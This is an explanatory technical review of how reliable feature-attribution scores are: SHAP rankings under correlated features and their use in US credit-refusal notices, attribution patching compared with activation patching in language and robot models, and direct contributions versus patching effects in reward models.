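| Tree depth | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
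| 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Uncorrected formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

The uncorrected formula gives values that are far too high for strong correlations and too low for deep trees with weak ones. SHAP scores vary further because the score per split isn't constant. On a set of breast cancer data, the standard deviation of the score per split across features was 35 per cent of the mean for trees of depth 1 and 66 per cent for depth 6. Equally useful features can therefore differ twofold in score, but nobody can use the formula to correct the scores of a particular model.

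The gap also depends on the type of model. The lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops the rest, so the ratio is infinite. In a random forest, each tree is trained without using the errors of the others, and the ratio should approach 1 as the forest grows. Caraker and colleagues derived both results but didn't test them.

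### No ranking is faithful, stable and complete

Their main theorem doesn't need the formula. It concerns global scores, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value, and uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's score for the first is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
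- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP values, which is about their sum.)

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first a higher score and another gives the second a higher score. For example, model A gives income a higher score than the debt ratio, and model B does the reverse. Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful to both models. Because it is complete, it puts either income or the debt ratio first. If it puts income first, it must also do so for model B, because it is stable. But then it isn't faithful to B, which gives the debt ratio the higher score. If it puts the debt ratio first, model A produces the same contradiction.

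Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. Their full formalisation has 305 theorems and 16 axioms, but the main theorem uses none of the axioms and assumes only the Rashomon property. The check also exposed two contradictions in their original axioms. Lean can't show whether the axioms describe real boosting programs.

The proof is short because its hypothesis already assumes the conflict, and Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that a fixed ranking's failure to agree with conflicting models is little more than the definition of the Rashomon property. The important question is therefore whether real training runs produce such conflicts. They do when features are perfectly interchangeable. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged and the training procedure treats all features alike, every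 model is as likely as the same model with the two features swapped, so each feature ranks above the other half the time. Real features are rarely interchangeable, so how often their order changes has to be measured.

Conditional SHAP values, which take the correlation into account, reduce the conflict. If the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.85, the applicant's scores become −5.45 for income and −4.55 for the debt ratio in model A, and the two scores are swapped in model B. The larger score is 1.2 times the smaller one, down from four times, but the two models still rank the features in opposite orders.

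### How often the order changes

To find out how common this is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if the order of at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 was reversed in more than 10 per cent of the models, meaning at least three of the 20. Fifty-two datasets (68 per cent) were unstable.

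A pair with a true reversal rate of 10 per cent meets the criterion only 32 per cent of the time, so Caraker and colleagues call the 68 per cent share of unstable datasets a lower bound. But the test can also overcount, because a pair with a true rate of 5 per cent meets the criterion 7.5 per cent of the time, and one pair is enough to classify a dataset as unstable. With ten such pairs, if they are independent, the chance that at least one meets it is 54 per cent. This may partly explain why the share of unstable datasets rose from 35 per cent among those with fewer than 20 features to 93 per cent among those with 20 or more. The criterion also ignores where a pair stands in the ranking, so an unstable dataset can still have a stable top three.

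The financial case studies show that correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In the Lending Club data, which cover 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age has about three times the score. Neither this pair nor the other two correlated pairs were unstable. In the German Credit data, an applicant's job and telephone ownership swapped places in 40 per cent of models, but neither feature ranks in the top four.

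Caraker and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a lender whose models rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. In their own simulation of credit data, these two features swapped ranks in only 8 per cent of cases, despite a correlation of 0.99. Income and credit score, which had a correlation of 0.98, never swapped.

Reasons for individual refusals varied more in another simulation, which had 10,000 applications and five income features, such as salary and bonus, correlated at 0.7. For 43.2 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which of 25 models the lender used, and for 71.8 per cent, the top two reasons did. These figures seem to include every applicant for whom any of the 25 models disagreed, so two models chosen at random would disagree less often.

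### Testing a pair and averaging over models

To test whether a pair's order is secure, a lender can train several models and subtract one feature's global score from the other's in each. The test statistic is

Z = |mean difference| / (s/√M),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and M is the number of models. Suppose income's score minus the debt ratio's is 3, −2, 2, −1 and 1 in five models. The mean is 0.6, s is 2.07 and Z is 0.65. Caraker and colleagues treat a pair as unstable if Z is below 1.96, so this lender shouldn't claim that either feature comes first.

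The paper says that no more than about 2.5 per cent of models reverse the order of a pair of features with Z of at least 1.96. But by the paper's own formula, the share of models that reverse the average order is approximately Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and M is the number of models. For Z = 1.96, this is 19 per cent with five models and 35 per cent with 25. Training more models makes the average order more certain without making any single model more likely to produce the same order.

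For unstable pairs, Caraker and colleagues recommend a method they call DASH, which averages each feature's score over at least 25 models and reports a tie if the averages are still too close to separate. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, DASH lowered the reversal rate from 18.7 to 3.7 per cent. For two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98, it lowered the rate only from 45 to 30 per cent.

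A reversal rate of 5 per cent requires about 2.71 × s²/d² models, where d is the true average difference. If the true difference in the income example is 0.6, the lender needs 33 models. Ranking the tumour measurements takes about 120. If two features are exactly equal, no number of models will settle their order, and only reporting a tie avoids an arbitrary answer.

### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

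Rankings have a legal use in the United States. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to explain refusals and other adverse actions. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the explanation must be specific and give the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

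The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires lenders that use a scoring system to give only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored, and to include every factor that was a principal reason. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

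This calls for a top-k reading, in the terms of the first section's table. The commentary doesn't require lenders to rank the reasons or state how much each one counted. If income and the debt ratio are both on the list, it doesn't matter which scored higher. A reversal matters if the lender gives only one reason or has one place left on the list for the two features. Caraker and colleagues describe a notice that cites "insufficient income" after one seed and "excessive debt-to-income ratio" after another, but the lender in their example could cite both.

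Lenders need the size of the scores to choose which reasons to give. Two methods that the commentary accepts can rank the factors differently. One finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for the debt ratio. People who only just passed average 28 and 34, so her shortfalls are 8 and 4, and income comes first. All applicants average 30 and 42, so her shortfalls are 10 and 12, and the debt ratio comes first.

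If a scoring system only adds up points, SHAP values computed with the same baseline would rank the features in the same order as the shortfalls. In a model with interactions, the order might differ. The commentary allows other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of the two methods it describes.

These requirements remain in place after recent changes. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which applied the notice requirements to complex algorithms, but the requirements themselves are in Regulation B. The CFPB amended that regulation in April 2026, effective 21 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists three changes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, and none concerns the reasons for a refusal.

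Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) that a Colorado law will go further from 1 January 2027, requiring banks to show customers all the data that an AI used to deny them a loan and to give them a way to correct mistakes. Banks can disclose all the data without ranking it.

### One applicant and one deployed model

An applicant might object that the other seeds are irrelevant because only one model refused her. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed training pipeline with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking, and that the instability appears when someone retrains or compares models. When they turned off random sampling of rows and features, XGBoost produced identical rankings for all 50 seeds. Training on different samples of the data still changed the order of some features.

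For a refusal notice, the objection seems right. If model A refused the applicant, −8 is the correct score for her income, because replacing her income with the average would raise her rating from 50 to 58. Averaging over models A and B gives −5 for each feature, which describes neither model. The averaged scores could also breach Regulation B. For example, if the deployed model were a lasso that had dropped the debt ratio, the average over many seeds might still list the debt ratio among the reasons for refusal, although the deployed model never scored it.

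Caraker and colleagues suggest a notice saying that income and the debt ratio are jointly the main risk factors. That notice is accurate for a model that relies on both about equally, but in model A income accounts for eight of the ten points the applicant lost. The global average also doesn't show which features counted against her.

They also argue that rankings for individuals are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones, but they assume that the gap between two scores is the same for an individual as for the population. An applicant with an ordinary income and very large debts may have a much wider gap, and her main reason may be the same under every seed.

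Whether other seeds matter depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This model took 8 points off her rating because of her income" | Interventions on the deployed model |
| "Models trained this way rely more on income than on the debt ratio" | Scores or interventions from many training runs |
| "Income predicts default better than the debt ratio" | Records of past borrowers, for example to compare models trained without one feature or the other |
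| "She would be less likely to default if she earned more" | Evidence about cause and effect among borrowers |

The average over 25 models is evidence for the second claim but doesn't establish the third, because a training procedure may favour one of two equally predictive features under every seed.

The seed can also change the decision. An applicant who is one unit below average on income and one unit above on the debt ratio gets a 54 from model A and a 66 from model B. With a pass mark of 60, she fails under model A and passes under model B. A notice that cites income would describe model A correctly, but she wouldn't learn from it that she would have passed under an equally accurate model. The lender could discover this by comparing her ratings across several models, but might miss it by comparing SHAP rankings.

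### Audits for proxy discrimination

The distinction between a model and its training procedure also matters for audits. A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for race. PYMNTS reported in *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending.

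Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem to an audit that flags a proxy if it scores higher than a correlated, legitimate feature of similar importance. The audit flags the proxy in about half of all training runs, so two auditors who each train their own model reach opposite conclusions half the time. Caraker and colleagues conclude that such audits are unreliable, but this disagreement comes from variation between training runs. Two auditors who examine the same deployed model will get the same scores, apart from sampling error, and those scores may describe the model correctly.

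Even a correct ranking can be a poor test of discrimination. Suppose the second feature in models A and B is a score for the applicant's postcode instead of the debt ratio. The postcode ranks below income in model A and above it in model B. Suppose also that a racial group averages one unit below the population on both features. Its average rating is 50 in both models, 10 points below the population's. A lender could therefore choose model A to make the postcode look unimportant without narrowing that gap.

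It is currently unclear which of these facts matters under US law. The April 2026 amendments removed the provisions of Regulation B that supported claims of disparate impact, which are based on a policy's unequal effects. Greenberg Traurig notes that courts may disagree with the Bureau's interpretation. Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the changes on 29 October 2026. An auditor can measure both facts directly. Raising the postcode score by one unit adds 2 points to a rating in model A and 8 in model B, and the gap in average ratings is 10 points in both models.

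## Attribution patching compared with activation patching

A lender can find out how a credit model responds to one feature by changing the feature and running the model again. A large language model has too many parts to test each one this way. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations when Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, processes a text of 1,024 tokens. Testing each activation would require another run of the model.

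Attribution patching estimates the results of all these tests from one gradient calculation. Each score should equal the effect of intervening on one component, in the same units, whereas attention weights and saliency scores have no definite quantity to match. Attribution patching therefore allows the cleanest test of whether scores are accurate as rankings, as quantities, or as both, because the correct value of each score is already defined.

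### One pair of sentences, two procedures

Both procedures start from two inputs that differ in one detail. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the clean sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". In the corrupted version, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The output of interest is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose this difference is 3 for the clean sentence and −3 for the corrupted one.

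Activation patching then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean sentence and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and record the logit difference, −3.
3. Run it on the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its stored clean value. The later layers work with the new value.
4. Subtract the old logit difference from the new one. If the new one is −1.5, the head has an effect of 1.5 logits.

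Steps 3 and 4 have to be repeated for every component. Attribution patching keeps the first two steps and replaces the rest with a single backward pass, which calculates the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every activation in the corrupted run. The score of a component is

(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient,

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Two forward passes and one backward pass thus give a score for every component at once. Nanda estimates that for every attention head at every position of a 100-token text in GPT-2 XL, this is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching.

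An experimenter can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, as Kramár and colleagues do. This tests whether the answer depends on a component, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that component is enough to restore the answer. If either of two heads is enough by itself, patching one head has a large effect in the corrupted run but none in the clean run. A fair comparison of attribution scores with patching effects therefore has to use the same direction for both.

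### A straight-line estimate

Let a be a component's activation before patching, a + δ its replacement, and M the output as a function of that activation. A Taylor expansion splits the intervention effect into three parts:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The first term on the right is the attribution patching score. The second depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Suppose an activation is a single number that changes from 2 to 5, and the gradient at 2 is 0.4. The score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 logits. If the second derivative is 0.05, the second term adds ½ × 0.05 × 9 = 0.225. If the measured effect is 1.5, the remainder is 0.075.

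The attribution patching score would be exact if the output were linear, so the choice of output matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference because most patching effects are linear and additive in logits. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and shrink them elsewhere.

Attribution patching fails completely when the output is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a popular choice that measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. The divergence is zero before any patching and can't go below zero, so the unpatched run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that every component then gets a score of zero, whatever its effect.

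Attribution patching makes a straight-line estimate, which is more accurate for small changes than for large ones. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the estimates agreed well with measured effects for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers. They agreed poorly for the first feed-forward layer and for the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Replacing that whole total is a larger change than replacing one head's output.

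Kramár and colleagues describe two ways an important component can get a score near zero. One is saturation in the attention softmax, which occurs when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. The other is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the output directly and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the second path by 10 per cent, the score is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

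They address saturation by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model. To address cancellation, they calculate the scores repeatedly, each time ignoring the gradient through one layer, and average the absolute values. Even without these fixes, attribution patching found the most important components of Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, with less computation than the alternatives they tested, such as patching random groups of components.

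An attribution score can be informative even when it disagrees with the measured effect. GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which take over when certain other heads stop working, so patching one of those other heads may change nothing. Nanda notes that the gradient can still give the patched head a large score, which reveals a redundant component that activation patching misses. But the score is wrong as an estimate of the patching effect, and may even have the wrong sign.

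### Known circuits and weakly matched effects

An early test compared attribution patching scores with circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand. A circuit is the part of a model that performs a particular task, and its edges are the connections between components. Syed and colleagues scored every edge in the model, kept the k edges with the largest absolute scores, and counted how many belonged to the known circuit for different values of k. The comparison method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time and uses activation patching to decide which to keep.

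The three tasks were naming the indirect object, completing a span of years with a later year, and continuing a Python function's documentation (the docstring task). Attribution patching recovered the circuit best on two tasks, and ACDC with the Kullback-Leibler divergence did best on the third. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

This is good evidence for the top-k reading, although circuits found by hand are themselves imperfect. It isn't evidence about the size of effects. In a direct comparison on the docstring task, the scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues infer from this slope that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

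That inference doesn't follow. The rightmost edge in the plot has too high a score, so the scores must be on the horizontal axis and the line predicts effects from scores. Its slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the effects to the spread of the scores. The slope is 0.531 and the correlation is √0.27, or about 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02 and the effects vary about as much as the scores do. If every score were twice the effect, the ratio would be 0.5 and the correlation would be 1.

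Scatter explains the shallow slope. Swapping the axes would give a slope of about 0.51, which could equally suggest that the scores are half the size of the effects. An auditor could correct a uniform doubling by dividing every score by two, but this would not remove scatter. R² also gives no definite information about the order of the scores, and a few extreme edges can lower it.

Some of the extreme edges came from the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. When Syed and colleagues moved one of these edges gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the output rose steeply and then levelled off, so the initial gradient overstated the total change. They suggest that a mixture of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model. They also found that running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had selected improved the result, and they recommend using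 attribution patching first and then ACDC.

### Errors in size and in order

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching scores with the effects measured by activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest measured effects, averaged the absolute errors of their scores, and divided by the range of all the measured effects. This top-5 relative error ranged from 7 per cent for Gemma-2-2B on the later-year task to 69 per cent for Pythia-410M on factual questions.

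For some of these combinations, they also ranked all the attention heads by score and by effect, after averaging each over the prompts. The table shows both results. The last column converts Kendall's tau into the share of head pairs in the right order, assuming no ties.

| Model and task | Top-5 relative error | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, factual questions | 52% | 0.72 | 86% |
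| GPT-2, later year | 44% | 0.69 | 84% |
| Pythia-410M, later year | 36% | 0.58 | 79% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22% | 0.35 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 20% | 0.41 | 70% |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18% | 0.57 | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 17% | 0.65 | 83% |

The combination with the largest error in size has the most accurate ranking, and the two with the lowest tau have errors of only about 20 per cent. This is partly because the first column covers the five largest effects, while tau also counts the many pairs of heads that do almost nothing. Still, a researcher couldn't have inferred one column from the other.

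Even the short list can be wrong on individual prompts. On factual questions, the top five heads by score included only 31 to 47 per cent of the true top five in three models, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. Averaging scores over prompts before ranking seems to help a lot. For Gemma-2-2B on factual questions, the overlap on individual prompts was 47 per cent, but ranking by average scores recovered all of the top five heads.

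The high errors on factual questions may not all come from the straight-line estimate. Zhang and Wang also applied integrated gradients to each head, in ten steps from the old activation to the new one. Completeness guarantees that this method reproduces the measured effect exactly if the steps are fine enough. But for Pythia-410M on factual questions, its error was still 64 per cent. A second path method, described below, should also converge on the right answer, but it had the same error. Either the output changes abruptly between steps, or the gradient calculations and the measurements were for slightly different interventions. The errors on the indirect-object task are more likely to be approximation errors, because in most models the path methods removed most of them.

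Attribution patching can underestimate an attention head's effect by enough to misrank it. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 detects repeated words, which helps the model identify John as a name that has already appeared. Over 50 prompts, its effect measured by activation patching was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Its attribution patching score was 0.174, which was 4.4 times too small and ranked it 27th. A researcher who kept the 20 highest-scoring heads would have missed this one, although the list would have included the other 19 heads that belonged there.

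### Flagging and correcting doubtful scores

Zhang and Wang use the second term of the Taylor expansion to estimate which scores are doubtful. Their reliability score is

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|,

the size of the first neglected term relative to the attribution patching score. In the earlier example with a score of 1.2, R is 0.225 / 1.2, or about 0.19. A value near 1 means that the neglected term is as large as the score itself. (Despite its name, a high reliability score means an unreliable estimate.)

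On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a test that flags every component with R above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of those whose relative error exceeded 50 per cent. It flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of the flags were correct. These rates imply that about 3 per cent of the unflagged components also had errors that large. The test can help decide which components to check, but it is too crude to decide which to discard. When Zhang and Wang grouped the components into quarters by effect size, the AUROC was above 0.97 in each of the upper three, compared with 0.70 overall, so most of the test's mistakes concern components with tiny effects.

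Adding the second term to the score gives a corrected estimate. The full Hessian H would be enormous, but differentiating the gradient in the direction δ gives the product Hδ without constructing H. With this Hessian-vector product, the calculation takes about three times as much compute as ordinary attribution patching. The second term must use the curvature of the whole network downstream of the component. Zhang and Wang found this curvature to be 2 to 66 times as large as that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

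This may explain why repairs aimed at one spot reduce the error less than the Hessian correction does. On a set of 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, Kramár and colleagues' repairs lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent, and the Hessian correction lowered it to 1.0 per cent. For neurons, measured before their activation function, the repairs lowered it only from 35.2 to 33.8 per cent, and the Hessian correction lowered it to 11.7 per cent.

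For head 11 of layer 4, the correction raised the score from 0.174 to 0.404 and its rank from 27th to 12th, but the corrected score is still only about half the measured effect. R was 1.32, well above the threshold, but the actual error was 3.4 times the original score. The correction removed 0.230 of the error and left 0.361, so the second-order term did not account for most of it.

On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, the correction made the scores worse, raising the top-5 relative error from 22 to 47 per cent. The function M = 1 − exp(−x) shows how this can happen. It rises by 0.98 as x goes from 0 to 4. Its gradient at 0 is 1, so the first-order estimate is 4. The second-order term is −8, which makes the corrected estimate −4. The correction has the right sign but overshoots, leaving the estimate further from the true value than before.

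Dividing the path into several steps and correcting each one avoids this. With five steps, the estimate for the simple function is 0.86, and the error on the Pythia task fell to 18 per cent. The single-step correction had also made the ranking worse, lowering the score for recovering the top five heads from a perfect score to 0.70.

The correction generally changes the sizes of the scores much more than their order. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, a single step lowered the error from 18 to 12 per cent and five steps lowered it to 3, but the single step left Kendall's tau at 0.57. The order improved mostly near the cut-off for the short list. On GPT-2's later-year task, for example, the five-step scores recovered 83 per cent of the true top five, up from 70 per cent.

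### Correcting many scores with a few measurements

Researchers can also learn about the errors by measuring some of the effects. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) looked for patterns in these errors that would let a few measurements improve many scores. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error, and components with large errors on one set of prompts tended to have large errors on another. On a single prompt, the errors of different components often had the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's errors shared a sign in 43 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

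Their method, Guided-AP, exploits the shared sign. It exactly measures 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. It first sorts the neurons into eight equal groups by the absolute size of their scores and measures eight from each group. It then adds the median error of these 64 neurons to the score of every neuron it doesn't measure. The other 192 measurements go to the neurons with the largest scores.

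Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with spending the same computing time on measuring only the largest scores. Guided-AP's mean absolute error was 17 per cent lower on the indirect-object task, 26 per cent lower on factual questions and 20 per cent lower on subject-verb agreement. Both methods found almost all of the ten largest effects.

The unchanged top ten is unsurprising, because both methods measure the neurons with the largest scores. Adding a constant to all the other scores also preserves their signed order, although their order by absolute size can change. The gain in accuracy comes mainly from thousands of neurons whose effects are too small to put them on a short list.

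The uncorrected scores were already quite accurate in this setting. On 30 prompts per task, their absolute errors added up to 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of the total absolute effect. This figure isn't comparable with Zhang and Wang's much larger top-5 errors, because it covers a whole layer and theirs cover only the five largest effects. Replacing a single neuron is also a smaller change than replacing the output of an attention head, so a straight line should fit better.

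When Zhang and colleagues estimated the shift from the 256 neurons with the largest scores instead of a representative sample, the error rose in eight of nine combinations of model and task. It nearly doubled in two of the three tasks on Gemma-2-9B. Components with large scores have unusual errors, so checking only those components gives a misleading picture of the rest.

A second version of the method uses measurements from earlier prompts. For two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 measurements on 50 prompts, calculated each attention head's average error, and used it to correct the head's average score on 100 new prompts. On factual questions, this lowered the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent without any measurements on the new prompts. On the indirect-object task, it raised the error for one of the two models by 52 per cent. The 1,600 measurements were concentrated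 on prompts where a head's score was large, and a head's error on those prompts may differ from its error on the others.

None of these corrections to averages clearly improved recall of the ten largest effects. A related method estimates the likely errors from curvature and uses those estimates to decide what to measure. In one setting, it lowered the mean absolute error by 11 per cent, but top-ten recall also fell, from 99.2 to 97.0 per cent. Although the loss is small, it shows that a method can make scores more accurate as quantities and less accurate as a ranking.

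The same experiments cast doubt on the value of elaborate gradient corrections. On Gemma-2-9B, applying the five-step Hessian correction to 256 neurons took about 170 seconds per layer, while measuring the effects of all 14,336 neurons exactly took 53 to 125 seconds. Other software might be faster, and the single-step correction took only 19 seconds, but Guided-AP was more accurate than either correction and took less than 3 seconds. Once a researcher has chosen which components need a better estimate, patching them seems to be faster and exact.

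### Two robot models

Most of this evidence comes from language models, and the agreement between scores and effects might not hold for other systems. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They corrupted the instruction in five ways, including replacing a word with a synonym, reversing a direction such as "left", and deleting the whole text. They then patched the attention output of selected layers in the module that generates the robot's movements, and measured the effect on the model's error in predicting the movement from a recorded demonstration.

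| Model | Spearman's rho | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.972 | 0.946 |
| π0.5 | 0.097 | 0.089 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.251 | 0.097 |

In GR00T N1.7, the attribution scores agreed closely with the measured effects in both order and size, so a researcher could rank the layers by score with some confidence. But a high Pearson correlation doesn't show that the scores are correct as quantities. In π0.5, neither the correlation for order nor the one for size was distinguishable from zero.

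Reversed directions caused the worst errors in π0.5. For four layers, the scores were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, which suggests almost no effect. The measured effects, about −0.05 to −0.35, had the opposite sign and were at least 38 times as large in magnitude. A researcher who screened these layers by score would have dismissed some that mattered a great deal. Leaving out the reversed directions improved the ranking somewhat but hardly changed the Pearson correlation.

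Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the layers between the patch and the output together produce a strongly non-linear response. GR00T N1.7 takes in language through separate attention layers, while π0.5 does so through attention that it shares with its language model. The models also differ in other ways, so the cause remains uncertain. Which model had the good scores could not be determined from the scores alone, and finding out required activation patching on some of the layers.

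### Screening by rank, then measuring

These results support using attribution patching to decide what to measure. Kramár and colleagues go down the list from the largest absolute score and patch each component in turn. A component whose score is too high does little harm, because its measured effect exposes the mistake. A component whose score is too low may never be reached. The list should therefore be a good deal longer than the number of components the researcher hopes to find. In GPT-2's indirect-object task, a list of 30 heads would have included the one that a list of 20 missed. (With only 144 heads, one might as well measure them all.)

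A random sample of the low scorers then shows how much the screening may have missed. If 300 randomly chosen low scorers all have negligible effects, we can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the low scorers have larger effects, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But in a layer with 14,000 neurons, 1 per cent is 140 neurons, so the sample is better at exposing a general failure, as in π0.5, than at finding a single important component.

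To search for single components, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of low-scoring components together. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect, and a statistical test limits how large an effect the screening could have missed. Each run provides information about every component, so for average effects over many prompts, this takes much less compute than measuring the top 1,024 components on each prompt.

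The assumption that effects add up fails for components that can substitute for each other. If two such heads both score low, patching all the low-scoring components at once would show that the list of important components is incomplete, but not which heads are missing.

The researcher can report the measured effect of each shortlisted component as a quantity, for the chosen pair of inputs, output and direction of patching. These measurements replace the attribution scores for those components. For the rest, the researcher can say only that the screening didn't select them, and report whatever limit on their effects the sample of low scorers provides.

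## Direct contributions and patching effects in a reward model

Attribution patching approximates an effect that researchers can also measure. Another common score, the direct contribution, is exact but measures a different quantity. It is the amount a component itself adds to the output, excluding its effects through later components. Reward models are convenient for comparing direct contributions with patching effects because they output a single number.

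Developers use reward models to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. If the reward model gives high scores for the wrong things, the chatbot is likely to learn them too, so it matters which components of the reward model produce the score.

### How the score splits into contributions

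To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last step, which predicts the next token, with a formula that returns one number:

r = w · h + b.

Here h is the residual stream at the last token of the answer, and w and b are fixed after training. Each layer adds the output of its attention part and then that of its feed-forward network to the residual stream, so h is the sum of the initial embedding e and all these outputs. The score therefore splits into

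r = w · e + Σ_l (w · a_l + w · m_l) + b,

where a_l and m_l are the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer l. Each term is a direct contribution. If w is (1, −2) and a component adds (3, 1) to the residual stream, its direct contribution is 3 − 2 = 1 point.

These contributions seem ideal for reading as quantities, because they are in units of the score and add up to it. The model rescales h just before the last step, so the split is exact only if we hold the scaling factor at its value for that input. *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, leaves the rescaling out of its contributions, which introduces a small inconsistency.

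The split is less accurate for ArmoRM, one of the two models the paper examines. ArmoRM calculates 19 scores and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The library uses the plain average of the 19 directions as w, so the contributions it computes for ArmoRM are approximations. The other model, Skywork, has a single score.

### Contributions and effects on single pairs of answers

Both models have 32 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward network, which makes 64 components. *reward-lens* calculated their contributions on 200 pairs of answers for each of three dimensions: helpfulness, correctness and safety. For each model and dimension, the last feed-forward network was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of the 200 pairs. An auditor might conclude that both models form their judgement at the end.

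Patching gave different results. For one pair per dimension, the library ran the model on the better answer and replaced one component's output at a time with that component's output on the worse answer. The table shows the three highest-ranking components for Skywork's helpfulness pair, with layers counted from 1.

| Rank | By direct contribution | By patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed-forward network, layer 32 (5.60) | Feed-forward network, layer 1 (30.31) |
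| 2 | Feed-forward network, layer 31 (1.90) | Feed-forward network, layer 2 (11.53) |
| 3 | Feed-forward network, layer 30 (0.91) | Attention, layer 1 (6.09) |

The late networks with the largest contributions had patching effects near zero. On the correctness pair, the largest effects came from attention in layers 12, 10 and 15, in the middle of the model. The next table gives Spearman's rho between the absolute contributions and absolute effects of all 64 components, with p-values in brackets.

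| Dimension | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | 0.125 (p = 0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | 0.075 (p = 0.556) |

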